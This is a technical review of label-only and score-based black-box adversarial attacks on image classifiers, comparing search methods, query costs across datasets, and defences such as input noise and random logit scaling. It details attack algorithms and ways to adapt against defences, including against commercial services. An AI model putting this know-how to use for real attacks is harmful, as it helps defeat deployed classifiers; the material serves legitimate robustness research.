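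Comparing a good search with a good gradient attack is more informative. If the search finds many more errors, the gradient was probably misleading. On two digit classifiers trained to resist the ℓ∞ attack used in the test, Square Attack with 50 restarts came within one percentage point of the best published results, which were mostly from gradient attacks. RIBA and PGD each fooled a leading robust CIFAR-10 model on 18 of 100 images. Close agreement between such different methods makes it more likely that the measured robustness is real.

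## Searching with only the predicted label

When a model returns only a label, most queries give the attacker no information about which direction to change the input. The label is constant across whole regions of input space and changes only at the decision boundary, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Small changes to the input are informative only near the boundary, where they can change the label.

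The attacker therefore uses distance as the objective. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the problem as

minimize d(x′, x) such that φ(x′) = 1

where d is the distance from the original image x, and φ is 1 if the candidate x′ has a label the attacker wants and −1 if not. The attacker has both images and can compute the distance without a query. The model's answer shows only whether the candidate is acceptable.

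### Reaching the region, then shortening the distance

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe the usual attack as having two stages. The attacker first finds any image with a wanted label, however far it is from the original. Random noise is often enough for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack usually starts from a real image of the target class. A binary search along the line between this image and the original then finds the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

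In the second stage, the attacker moves the image closer to the original while keeping the wanted label. A score-based attacker usually starts at or near the original and stays within an allowed distance of it while searching for a misclassified image. A label-only attacker has a misclassified image from the start, but it may look nothing like the original, so many papers report the distance an attack reaches after a given number of queries.

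The first stage is much harder in targeted attacks, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, treat it as their main bottleneck.

### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective attack on ImageNet networks to use labels alone without a surrogate model. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the model assigns to a wrong class. Each round runs as follows:

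1. Draw a random direction and take a small step that way, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same. This is a sideways step.
2. Submit the result. If it has the original label, discard it and draw again.
3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and submit that image. Keep it if the label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts both step lengths during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the step is too long and the attacker shortens it. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original when it fails too often, and ends the attack when that step is close to zero.

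Boundary Attack counts as search because it uses the model's predicted label to decide whether to keep each candidate. The perturbations it found were about as small as those from good gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini & Wagner attack, which both use gradients. But running Boundary Attack until it stopped improving took 1.2 million queries per image on average, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Boundary Attack's changes were hard to see long before it stopped improving. Ten runs on the same image converged to two different perturbations of similar size.

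### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, replaced the random walk with an orderly search for ℓ∞ attacks. They relied on the finding by Moon and colleagues that strong ℓ∞ perturbations mostly lie at the corners of the allowed box. For an image with n pixel values, the attacker chooses a direction d in {−1, +1}ⁿ, which specifies whether each value goes up or down. Starting at the original image x, the attacker moves along the ray x + r·d. The direction's radius is

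g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ c(x)

In other words, g(d) is how far the ray travels before it first meets a wrong label. Every pixel value changes by r, so g(d) is also the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, and the attack succeeds once g(d) ≤ ε. (Chen and Gu divide d by its length, √n. This multiplies every radius by √n and leaves their order unchanged.)

The radius gives the attacker a number to lower, although measuring it takes several queries. The search runs like this:

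1. Set every sign in d to +1 and measure g(d) by binary search.
2. Divide the pixel values into two blocks and flip all the signs in one of them.
3. Submit the point on the new ray at the best radius so far. If the model gives the original label, reject the new direction. This "fast check" takes one query.
4. If the label is wrong, use binary search between zero and the best radius to find the new, smaller radius, and keep the new direction.
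5. After trying every block, cut each block in half and repeat, until the radius is within ε or the queries run out.

A four-pixel image shows how this works. Suppose all four pixels have the value 0.5 and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.08. The model answers "cat" unless

3δ₁ + δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 2δ₄ ≥ 0.6

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The attacker doesn't know this rule and sees only the labels.

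| Direction | Radius used for the fast check | Label | New radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | none | not "cat" at 0.5 | 0.30 | starting direction |
| (−, −, +, +) | 0.30 | "cat" | not measured | reject |
| (+, +, −, −) | 0.30 | not "cat" | 0.10 | keep |
| (−, +, −, −) | 0.10 | "cat" | not measured | reject |
| (+, −, −, −) | 0.10 | "cat" | not measured | reject |
| (+, +, +, −) | 0.10 | "cat" | not measured | reject |
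| (+, +, −, +) | 0.10 | not "cat" | 0.06 | keep, and stop |

Each of the four rejected directions takes one query. Measuring the three radii to within 0.01 takes six, five and four queries, so the fast check saves many queries when most flips fail.

The example also illustrates a weakness that Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation. Flipping pixels 3 and 4 together helped only because the benefit from pixel 3 outweighed the harm from pixel 4. If the two effects had been equal, flipping the block would have given no improvement. Their attack tries to avoid this by choosing blocks that follow the pattern of the starting direction instead of cutting the image into equal parts.

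The final signs match those of the weights in the hidden rule, so the attacker has found the same direction as the fast gradient sign method. Liu and colleagues prove a more general link between sign flipping and the gradient's sign. Their results also show why blocks matter. Under their bound, with its constant set to 1, an attacker drawing sign directions at random would need about 15 trillion draws for a 50% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with a CIFAR-10 gradient.

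Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the version that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. Changing several signs together may still give a better direction. Both the fast check and the binary search assume that the label changes only once along a ray. If the ray enters a wrong class and then returns to the right one, the check may reject a good direction.

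On 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, averaging 574 queries per successful attack, and Inception-v3 on 98.9%, averaging 748. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions at the same radius. If only one of them fools the model, the attacker keeps that direction without measuring its exact radius.

### HopSkipJump and the geometric attacks

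Boundary Attack discards every failed candidate, although a failure also reveals something about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses both answers. At a boundary point xₜ, the attacker draws B random directions u_b of length 1, submits xₜ + δu_b for each, with δ a small step size, and computes

v = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b

Directions that produce a label the attacker wants count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary. In practice, the attacker also subtracts the average φ from each φ to reduce noise. The attacker then moves along v, halving the step until it produces a wanted label, and returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original.

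HopSkipJump doesn't count as a search-based attack under the definition used here, because it estimates the direction from an average that includes all B answers, and none of those test images becomes the next xₜ. The attacker does test candidates when choosing the step length. Estimating the direction this way makes better use of the queries. With 5,000 queries per image on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ₂ distance of 2.30 in untargeted attacks, compared with 31.95 for Boundary Attack.

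How HopSkipJump compares with RayS is less clear. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of images against ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues, however, report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ResNet, so at least half of their attacks were well within the 0.05 limit after half as many queries. They used only 100 images from ten classes, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chen and Gu's comparison probably understates HopSkipJump's performance.

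*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) avoids estimating the normal because the adversarial image doesn't improve while the attacker uses queries on the estimate. Instead, the attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the segment from the original image to the current boundary point. The segment and this direction define a plane, and the attacker tries points on the circle in that plane that has the segment as its diameter.

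If the current distance is D, a point on the circle at angle θ from the line is D·cos θ from the original. A successful point at 30 degrees shortens the distance by 13%. The attacker tries large angles first, on both sides of the line, and refines the first success by binary search. If every angle fails, the attacker discards the direction and draws another. The circle is a good choice because, if the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in the plane lies on it.

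SurFree counts as search because the attacker keeps or rejects each point based on that point's predicted label. With 500 queries on ImageNet, it reached an ℓ₂ distance of 10 or less on 44% of images, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump. By 10,000 queries, QEBA, which estimates the normal to the decision boundary using only coarse image patterns, had overtaken SurFree, with a mean distance of 2.09 compared with 2.72.

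*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It estimates the boundary's normal from labels, as HopSkipJump does, and uses that normal in place of SurFree's random direction to define the plane. It then finds the next boundary point by binary search along a semicircle in that plane. Most of its queries are used to estimate the normal, so it fits better with gradient estimation. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also estimates how sharply the boundary curves.

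Reza and colleagues measured the median ℓ₂ distance for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images:

| Attack | Search-based? | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | No | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| SurFree | Yes | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | Mostly no | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

HopSkipJump was at a disadvantage because it worked on every pixel value, while CGBA and SurFree used only some of the image's frequencies. CGBA still beat SurFree when both used the same share of frequencies, so estimating the normal can be worth the queries it takes. The case for pure search in ℓ₂ attacks is therefore weaker than Maho and colleagues suggested.

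The shape of the decision boundary makes targeted attacks harder. Reza and colleagues examined a few boundaries and found them fairly flat in untargeted attacks but sharply curved in targeted ones, where the target class occupied only a narrow region. They designed a variant, CGBA-H, for targeted attacks. After 5,000 queries, its median distance in these attacks was 21.83, about fifteen times CGBA's median in untargeted attacks.

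### DACES: a population with selective queries

Duwe, Münz and Hoos presented DACES in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a 2026 workshop paper at the computer-vision conference WACV. DACES uses a simplified version of CMA-ES that treats all the values as independent. For ImageNet, it also searches over a small grid of values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

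Each generation has about 23 candidates. A candidate's fitness is its ℓ₂ distance from the original, plus a very large penalty if the model labels it correctly. At the start, if the model labels every candidate near the original correctly, they all get the same penalty and the attacker can't tell which is closer to the boundary. DACES therefore begins by keeping the distribution centred on the original and quickly widening it until the model mislabels a candidate. Only then does the attacker start to optimize.

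To save queries, the attacker submits only some of each generation:

1. While the population is well inside the wrong class, submit only the candidate closest to the original. If its label is wrong, assume the same of the others.
2. Once that candidate gets the right label, submit roughly the closest quarter.
3. When three quarters of those have the right label, submit the whole population.

This allowed 80% more generations for the same number of queries. Duwe and colleagues also used automated configuration to choose the attack's settings.

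The tests covered four ordinary ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and a vision transformer) and three trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, they covered two ResNets, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer. Each test used 200 images and 30,000 queries per image.

The paper's main measure is the area under the curve of perturbation size against queries, where lower is better. DACES had the best average on ImageNet, at 146,325, followed by HopSkipJump at 186,050. But CGBA-H did far better than DACES on the vision transformer, scoring 103,177 compared with 214,425. On CIFAR-100, DACES came third on average, behind CGBA-H and HopSkipJump, so the paper's claim to the best average performance holds only for ImageNet.

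Even DACES's lead on ImageNet is doubtful. Duwe and colleagues report an area of 377,780 for CGBA-H on ResNet-50. Reza and colleagues reported 36,460 for the same attack and type of network over 20,000 queries. Extending that test to 30,000 queries at the final distance would add only about 6,000. The two papers' figures for HopSkipJump are much closer. CGBA-H may therefore have run badly in the DACES tests, and its original result would have beaten DACES on ResNet-50.

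The same doubt applies to the reported perturbation sizes. When the smallest perturbation found by any attack was used for each ImageNet image, the average ℓ₂ distance was 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it. A distance of 1.44 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1 would change each value by about one level on the 0-to-255 scale.

DACES's speed advantage is more convincing. On an H100 graphics processor, it averaged 25.0 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 75.2 for CGBA-H and 300.5 for an older CMA-ES attack that generates one candidate at a time. A population suits this hardware because the processor can classify many candidates together. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA-H took almost the same time, at 23.6 and 23.8 seconds.

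Duwe and colleagues also report a 100% success rate with the initial search. This figure is for untargeted attacks with no fixed perturbation budget, so it means only that the attacker found some misclassified image every time. That is fairly easy when the attacker can keep adding noise until the label changes. It is not comparable with the 99.8% for RayS, which had to stay within ε = 0.05.

### Direct search with convergence guarantees

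Few of these attacks come with a proof of how many queries they need, but direct search, an older family of optimization methods, does. Royer (2026) explained the basic version in a March talk, *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*. The attacker tries a set of directions around the current point, such as raising or lowering each pixel value. If one raises the model's loss by more than a set margin, the attacker moves there and doubles the step size. If none does, the attacker stays at the current point and halves the step size.

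The directions must cover the space well enough that at least one always points partly uphill. If the loss is smooth, the method then needs at most on the order of n²/τ² evaluations to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than τ, where n is the number of values and τ is a chosen tolerance. Searching in small random subspaces reduces this to the order of n/τ², with high probability. This is a large improvement for images with many pixels, but Royer still calls random subspaces "not enough for adversarial attacks".

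He and his colleagues therefore limited the search to low-rank perturbations, which a few row and column patterns can describe. They ran early tests on 75 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 30,720 evaluations per image. Trying a fixed set of directions worked well for the simplest perturbations, while random subspaces helped with more complex ones. No version reached the target loss on much more than half of the images.

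These guarantees are for finding a nearly flat point of the loss, which may not be an adversarial example. They also require loss values. With labels alone, the function is flat almost everywhere, so the method would stop at once. An attacker could instead apply direct search to a measured distance such as g(d), but each value would require a binary search, and the proof would apply only if that distance varied smoothly with direction.

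### Is hiding the scores enough protection?

Labels give an attacker much less information than scores, so a company can slow attacks on its model by returning only labels. RayS, which uses only labels, still succeeded on nearly every image. With the same ε and query limit, it needed about eight times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack on ResNet-50 and four times as many on Inception-v3. The experiments used different samples of images, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful.

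An attacker who can't see the scores can even end up using a better objective. Chen and Gu tested five CIFAR-10 defences with 40,000 queries per image. RayS was slightly weaker than the best gradient attacks on the two best-established defences, but on the other three it found more errors than every gradient and score-based attack they tried. One of these three kept 58.2% accuracy against Square Attack but only 42.5% against RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss computed from scores can be a poor measure of how close an image is to an error, whereas distance to the boundary measures this directly.

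Researchers have also tried label-only attacks on commercial systems. Brendel and colleagues attacked two image-recognition models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, without using the models' confidence scores. The attack succeeded on several images, but most needed changes of roughly 8 to 25 levels per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, far larger than on the ImageNet networks. Brendel and colleagues chose the images themselves and gave no overall success rate, so this shows only that such attacks were possible. More recently, Liu and colleagues report that their label-only attack succeeded against commercial services and that Blacklight, a defence that looks for similar queries, never detected it.

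Limiting queries protects a model more than hiding its scores does. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours, while RayS, which averaged 574 queries on ResNet-50, would take less than 20 seconds. Returning only labels gives the most protection against targeted attacks under a tight query limit. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median ℓ₂ distance was 9.75 in untargeted attacks and 71.99 in targeted ones.

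## How the cost grows with the task

According to Wang and colleagues' 2023 survey, finding the best adversarial example takes significantly more iterations and computation on complex datasets such as ImageNet. But some kinds of complexity make an attack easier.

### What a more complex dataset changes

Tasks differ most obviously in input dimension, the number of pixel values in an image. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 picture 3,072 and an ImageNet photograph 150,528 at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. With more values, there are more directions in which to change the image, so a random change is less likely to be useful.

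The number of classes also rises, from 10 in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 1,000 in ImageNet. An untargeted attacker can then succeed with any of 999 wrong classes instead of 9, while a targeted attacker must make the chosen class score higher than all 999 others.

More classes also tend to shrink the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest region that the model labels differently. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a photograph of one breed may be close to the regions for several others. The margin also depends on the network and the image.

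The same perturbation budget also allows a larger total change in a larger image. If an attacker changes each of n values by ε, the ℓ₂ distance between the new image and the original is ε√n. At ε = 0.05, that distance is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 19.4 for ImageNet, seven times as far.

### The argument from dimension

The theoretical case for the survey's claim rests on dimension. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a bound for random search that makes it possible to work out how the cost should grow. Let g be the objective, and suppose it is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. At each step t, the attacker draws a random change δₜ that averages zero and keeps it if g falls. The changes must meet two conditions:

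E‖δₜ‖² ≤ γₜ²C

E|⟨δₜ, v⟩| ≥ C̃γₜ‖v‖ for every direction v

Here E is the average over random draws, γₜ is the step size, and ⟨δₜ, v⟩ measures how far the change goes along v. The first condition limits the length of the steps. The second requires them to have some overlap with every direction, including the gradient that the attacker can't see. If the attacker takes T steps with γₜ = γ/√T, then

min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖ ≤ [2 / (γC̃√T)] × [g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2]

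The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, so the search eventually reaches a point where the objective is almost flat.

Dimension enters through C̃. Suppose the attacker draws each direction uniformly from all those in n dimensions. Then C = 1, and the average overlap with any fixed direction is about 0.8/√n. That is 0.014 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for ImageNet. With the best choice of γ, the bound on the gradient reaches a chosen tolerance τ after about

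T = 4πnLΔ / τ²

steps, where Δ is the total fall in the objective. The number of steps is proportional to n. An ImageNet photograph has exactly 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the bound is 49 times as high if L, Δ and τ stay the same.

A step's gain is proportional to its length times its overlap with the gradient, while the loss from curvature grows with the square of its length. The best step length is therefore proportional to the overlap, which makes the gain proportional to the overlap squared, or 1/n.

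This is an upper limit on the steps needed, so a search may need far fewer. It also applies to reaching a flat point with no perturbation budget, whereas an attacker can stop at the model's first mistake. The proof doesn't cover Square Attack itself, which gives every pixel in a square the same sign within each colour. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard, a square two pixels wide has no overlap with it, which violates the second condition. (Andriushchenko and colleagues print the pattern as (−1)^(kl), but the argument needs (−1)^(k+l).) The proof covers a version with a separate random sign for every value. If each square in that version covers a fixed share p of the image, the paper's constants give a bound proportional to n/p, which again predicts a factor of 49.

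A fixed ℓ∞ budget weakens the prediction further, because it allows longer steps in larger images. If an attacker on a linear model flips a random share p of an image's n values from one end of the budget to the other, each of those values moves by 2ε and the whole step has length 2ε√(pn). This length grows with √n, while the step's typical overlap with the best direction shrinks with 1/√n. The two effects cancel, so early in the search each query brings the image closer to the boundary by about 0.8ε√p on average, however many pixels there are. With ε = 0.05 and p = 5%, that is about 0.009 per query, so at this rate a boundary 0.5 away would take about 56 queries to reach on either dataset. Real networks aren't linear, and their curvature limits how long a useful step can be, but the cost clearly doesn't have to grow in proportion to dimension.

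### Query counts on small and large images

The measurements are nowhere near a factor of 49. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran five score-based attacks on undefended networks before testing a defence in *Random Logit Scaling*. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives average queries per successful untargeted attack.

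| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet ÷ CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 115 | 74 | 0.6 |
| SignHunter | 213 | 314 | 1.5 |
| Bandits | 213 | 428 | 2.0 |
| NES | 347 | 1,406 | 4.1 |
| ZO-signSGD | 371 | 1,615 | 4.4 |

Square Attack needed fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on every image in both datasets. Query counts rose most for NES and ZO-signSGD, which estimate gradients instead of searching. Some of that increase comes from the settings, since Dashtbani and colleagues used 60 samples per gradient estimate on ImageNet and 30 on CIFAR-10. ZO-signSGD's success rate also fell, from 95% on CIFAR-10 to 79% on ImageNet.

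*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the average number of queries fell from 137 to 77 for Square Attack and from 458 to 348 for Moon and colleagues' corner search, but rose from 466 to 1,032 for NES and from 457 to 1,235 for SimBA. SimBA's failure rate also rose, from 4% to 28%. SimBA takes small steps of a fixed size, so it probably gains little from the longer steps that a large image allows.

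The choice of network affects the number of queries about as much as the choice of dataset. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 31 queries for a VGG-16, 73 for a ResNet-50 and 197 for an Inception-v3. The median for the VGG-16 was one query, so the starting pattern of stripes was often enough. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Dashtbani and colleagues found that the VGG-16 took more than twice as many queries to attack as the ResNet-18.

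MNIST has the smallest images of the three datasets, but Andriushchenko and colleagues report query counts only for a network trained to resist attacks. With ε = 0.3, one run per image left the network with 87.0% accuracy, and the few successful runs took 299 queries on average. That is about four times the ResNet-50 figure, even though MNIST images have less than 1% as many values, so the network's training clearly affected the query count more than the size of the input did.

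A few hard images account for much of each average. On Inception-v3, the median was 24 queries, while the mean was 197. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 29 query-based attacks and found some images that no method could attack successfully or that required a great many queries. When they plotted the decision boundaries around a selection of images, the hard ones were far from any boundary. The averages were still stable across five samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, so samples of that size are large enough for comparisons.

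### Searching in fewer dimensions

Square Attack can need fewer queries on larger images partly because it starts by changing large squares instead of searching every pixel value separately. Its first squares each cover about 5% of the image, so 20 of them would cover an ImageNet photograph. Each square has a separate sign for each of three colours, which makes about 60 two-way choices. On CIFAR-10, the first squares are 7 pixels wide and about 21 of them would cover the image, which makes about 63 choices. These counts are rough because the attacker can place the squares anywhere, but the early search is about the same size on both datasets.

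Other attacks reduce the dimension in similar ways. Moon and colleagues' corner search starts with 192 choices, and Meunier and colleagues' grid of 30 by 30 tiles has 2,700 values. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA on ResNet-50, they started with 2,352 directions, the 28 by 28 smoothest wave patterns in each colour. Both the tiles and the wave patterns have fewer dimensions to search than a CIFAR-10 picture.

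This works because the gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. Suppose the gradient is 1 throughout a square block h pixels wide, and the attacker changes every pixel in the block by 2ε. If all the changes have the same sign, their overlap with the gradient is 2εh². With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel and the overlap is only about 2εh. Using a single sign in a block 50 pixels wide makes the step about 50 times as effective. Real gradients are less uniform, so the actual gain is smaller.

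But a restricted search may miss the shortest route to the boundary. Suppose a model makes a mistake when 3a + 4b reaches 5, where a and b are the changes to two pixels. The nearest such point is at an ℓ₂ distance of 1. If the attacker can change only b, the distance rises to 1.25, and if the attacker can change only a, it rises to 1.67. A coarse grid imposes many such restrictions, so it works best when the budget is large. With a small budget, the attacker may have to refine the grid and search more dimensions.

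The same geometry may make smaller images harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues shrank ImageNet images to various sizes and attacked them with the same ε. All the attacks did worse on smaller images, and plots of the model's loss showed the boundary was farther away in images 64 pixels wide than in those 224 pixels wide. Shrinking an image also makes it harder to classify, and for query-based attacks Zheng and colleagues counted only images that the model still classified correctly. Those may have been unusually easy images with wide margins, which would exaggerate the effect. Even so, the result is the opposite of what you would expect from the survey's claim.

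### Seven optimizers on two datasets

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared the datasets using seven general-purpose optimizers. These included a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and a method modelled on how wolves hunt. Each had a population of 500, up to 500 generations and its default settings. The objective rewarded a low probability for the true class, with an adjustable penalty on the size of the perturbation. With a small penalty, two of the optimizers had these untargeted success rates:

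| ε | Genetic, CIFAR-10 | Genetic, ImageNet | Differential evolution, CIFAR-10 | Differential evolution, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 90.0% | 59.7% | 80.0% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 100% |

With the same budget and penalty, all seven optimizers did better on ImageNet at 0.1 and 0.2. None succeeded at 0.01, although Zarzecki and Arabas describe attacks on ImageNet as "uniformly easier". They suggest that ImageNet images are closer to a wrong class because they have more dimensions and there are more classes.

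That explanation is plausible, but their experiment can't isolate it because the network changed along with the data. They attacked a small VGG-style network of their own on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The samples also seem to have been small, since the success rates change in steps of 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet, which suggests about 77 and 20 images. If the true success rate at ε = 0.01 were 2.6% on both datasets, a sample of 20 would still contain no successes 59% of the time.

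Moon and colleagues' corner search succeeded on most ImageNet images at ε = 0.01, though against a different network, so perturbations this small can work on ImageNet. The general-purpose optimizers scored zero at that size because they were poor at this task.

Many of their successes also involved little searching. Without the size penalty, differential evolution fooled the ImageNet network on 60% of images at ε = 0.1 and on all of them at 0.2, and every success came from the first, randomly drawn population. On CIFAR-10, it also found no successes after the first population, although about 40% of the images remained unsolved at ε = 0.2. These runs therefore mainly measured how robust each network was to random noise. At ε = 0.2, that noise can reach 51 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which is easy to see.

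In their other experiment, which is more informative about the search itself, they ran a simple local search on the same image with many random seeds. The search ended at different perturbations of varying quality, so the problem has many local optima. An attacker who wants any mistake needs only one optimum that is good enough, but finding the smallest perturbation requires comparing them.

### Where the cost does rise

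The survey's claim is more convincing if "best" means the smallest possible perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that attacks that minimize the perturbation need significantly more queries than attacks that only have to stay within a fixed budget. The argument from dimension is more relevant to minimization, because the attacker has to keep improving the image after the model first misclassifies it, until the perturbation is close to an optimum.

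A smaller perturbation budget has a similar effect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues cut ε from 0.05 to 4/255, or about 0.016, Square Attack's average query count on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652. On Inception-v3 it rose from 197 to 1,013, and the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 5.4%. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the score-based attacks they tested succeeded on more than 31% of ImageNet images at ε = 1/255, while all but one reached 100% at 32/255.

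Targeted attacks also need many more queries. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's average rose from 197 queries to 4,584 when the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen class. The average rose from 722 to 7,184 for the corner search and from 957 to 25,341 for Bandits. With an ℓ₂ budget, Square Attack still failed on 33.5% of targeted attempts after 60,000 queries, compared with 7.1% of untargeted ones after 10,000.

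All these targeted figures come from ImageNet, so they measure the effect of having a target and not the effect of moving to a larger dataset. The number of classes does seem to add to the difficulty, though. Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried to close the gap between the target class and its strongest rival. They suspect that this worked poorly because the strongest rival kept changing, so that later changes to the image cancelled earlier ones. They had better results with

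L = −f_t(x) + log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where f_t is the target's score and the sum covers every class. The attacker then pushes the target up against all its rivals at once.

Training a network to resist attacks can also increase the number of queries an attack needs more than a change of dataset does. In Qin and colleagues' tests, this training raised Square Attack's average from 137 queries to 1,135 on CIFAR-10 and from 77 to 1,109 on ImageNet. Against the networks trained this way, the attack failed on 50% of CIFAR-10 images and 16% of ImageNet images. The two networks came from different sources, so the gap between the failure rates may reflect how each was trained.

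A convolutional layer that processes 49 times as many pixels performs about 49 times as many multiplications, so someone attacking a model on their own hardware may do more computation on ImageNet even with fewer queries. Someone attacking a commercial service pays by the request, so the extra computation may not change what they pay. With the best search methods, an ordinary untargeted attack at ε = 0.05 doesn't need more iterations on a larger dataset.

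### Noise that spoils the comparison

A search depends on comparing scores, so a defender can raise its cost by making the comparisons unreliable. Qin and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it. Let h be the true change in the objective between the current image and a candidate. If the noise reverses the sign of the measured change, the attacker keeps a bad candidate or rejects a good one. They prove that

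P(wrong sign) ≤ 2L₀ν√n / |h|

where ν is the size of the noise and L₀ is the most that the objective can change per unit of distance. The bound follows from how far the noise moves the two images. Each moves by at most about ν√n on average, so the measured difference shifts by at most 2L₀ν√n on average, and the sign can be wrong only if the shift is at least as large as h. Small improvements are therefore the easiest to hide.

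If a candidate lowers the objective by 0.02 and noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.03, the attacker misjudges the candidate about 32% of the time. Averaging ten queries for each image cuts this to 7%, but each comparison then takes ten times as many queries.

Qin and colleagues tested this reply with a total limit of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten queries reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. But averaging raised the corner search's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 79.3%, perhaps because that attack makes so many separate measurements that it ran out of queries.

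An attacker can also take larger steps, which make the true change in the score stand out from the noise but are less precise. When Qin and colleagues raised the initial share of the image covered by each square from 30% to 50%, Square Attack needed twice as many queries.

When the attacker was allowed to adapt in both ways, noise of size 0.02 gave modest protection. It raised Square Attack's failure rate from 2% to 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and from zero to 10.1% on ImageNet. It also cut accuracy on ordinary images, from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. Noise worked better on networks already trained to resist attacks, which could tolerate more of it. With noise of size 0.05, the failure rate on such a network rose from 49.9% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 38.6% on ImageNet.

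### Rescaling or reshaping the scores

Random logit scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, changes the scores without changing the predicted label. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. For each query, the defender multiplies them all by the same random positive number m. The ratio between two classes' probabilities then becomes

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

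so the order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between them change. Suppose a model gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog". The true objective is 0.50. With m = 2 the attacker sees 0.83, and with m = 0.5 only 0.24, although the image hasn't changed.

Dashtbani and colleagues drew m from the range 0.5 to 1,000. Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 43% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and to 49% on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The average number of queries per success on ImageNet also fell, from 74 to 14, probably because only the early successes remained. Square Attack keeps its lowest score so far, so once a small m produces a falsely low score, later candidates rarely beat it and the search stalls. Without a defence, half of all attacks on a ResNet-50 succeed within 11 queries, and rescaling the scores does little to stop those.

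Averaging helps less against this defence than against noise. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 search steps, averaging ten queries per step raised Square Attack's success rate from 36% to 43% against the wide range of m. Against added noise of size 0.01, the rate rose from 57% to 83%. An attacker could also use ratios between score differences, because m multiplies every logit and so cancels out of them. Dashtbani and colleagues don't report testing such an attacker, so their results may overstate the protection.

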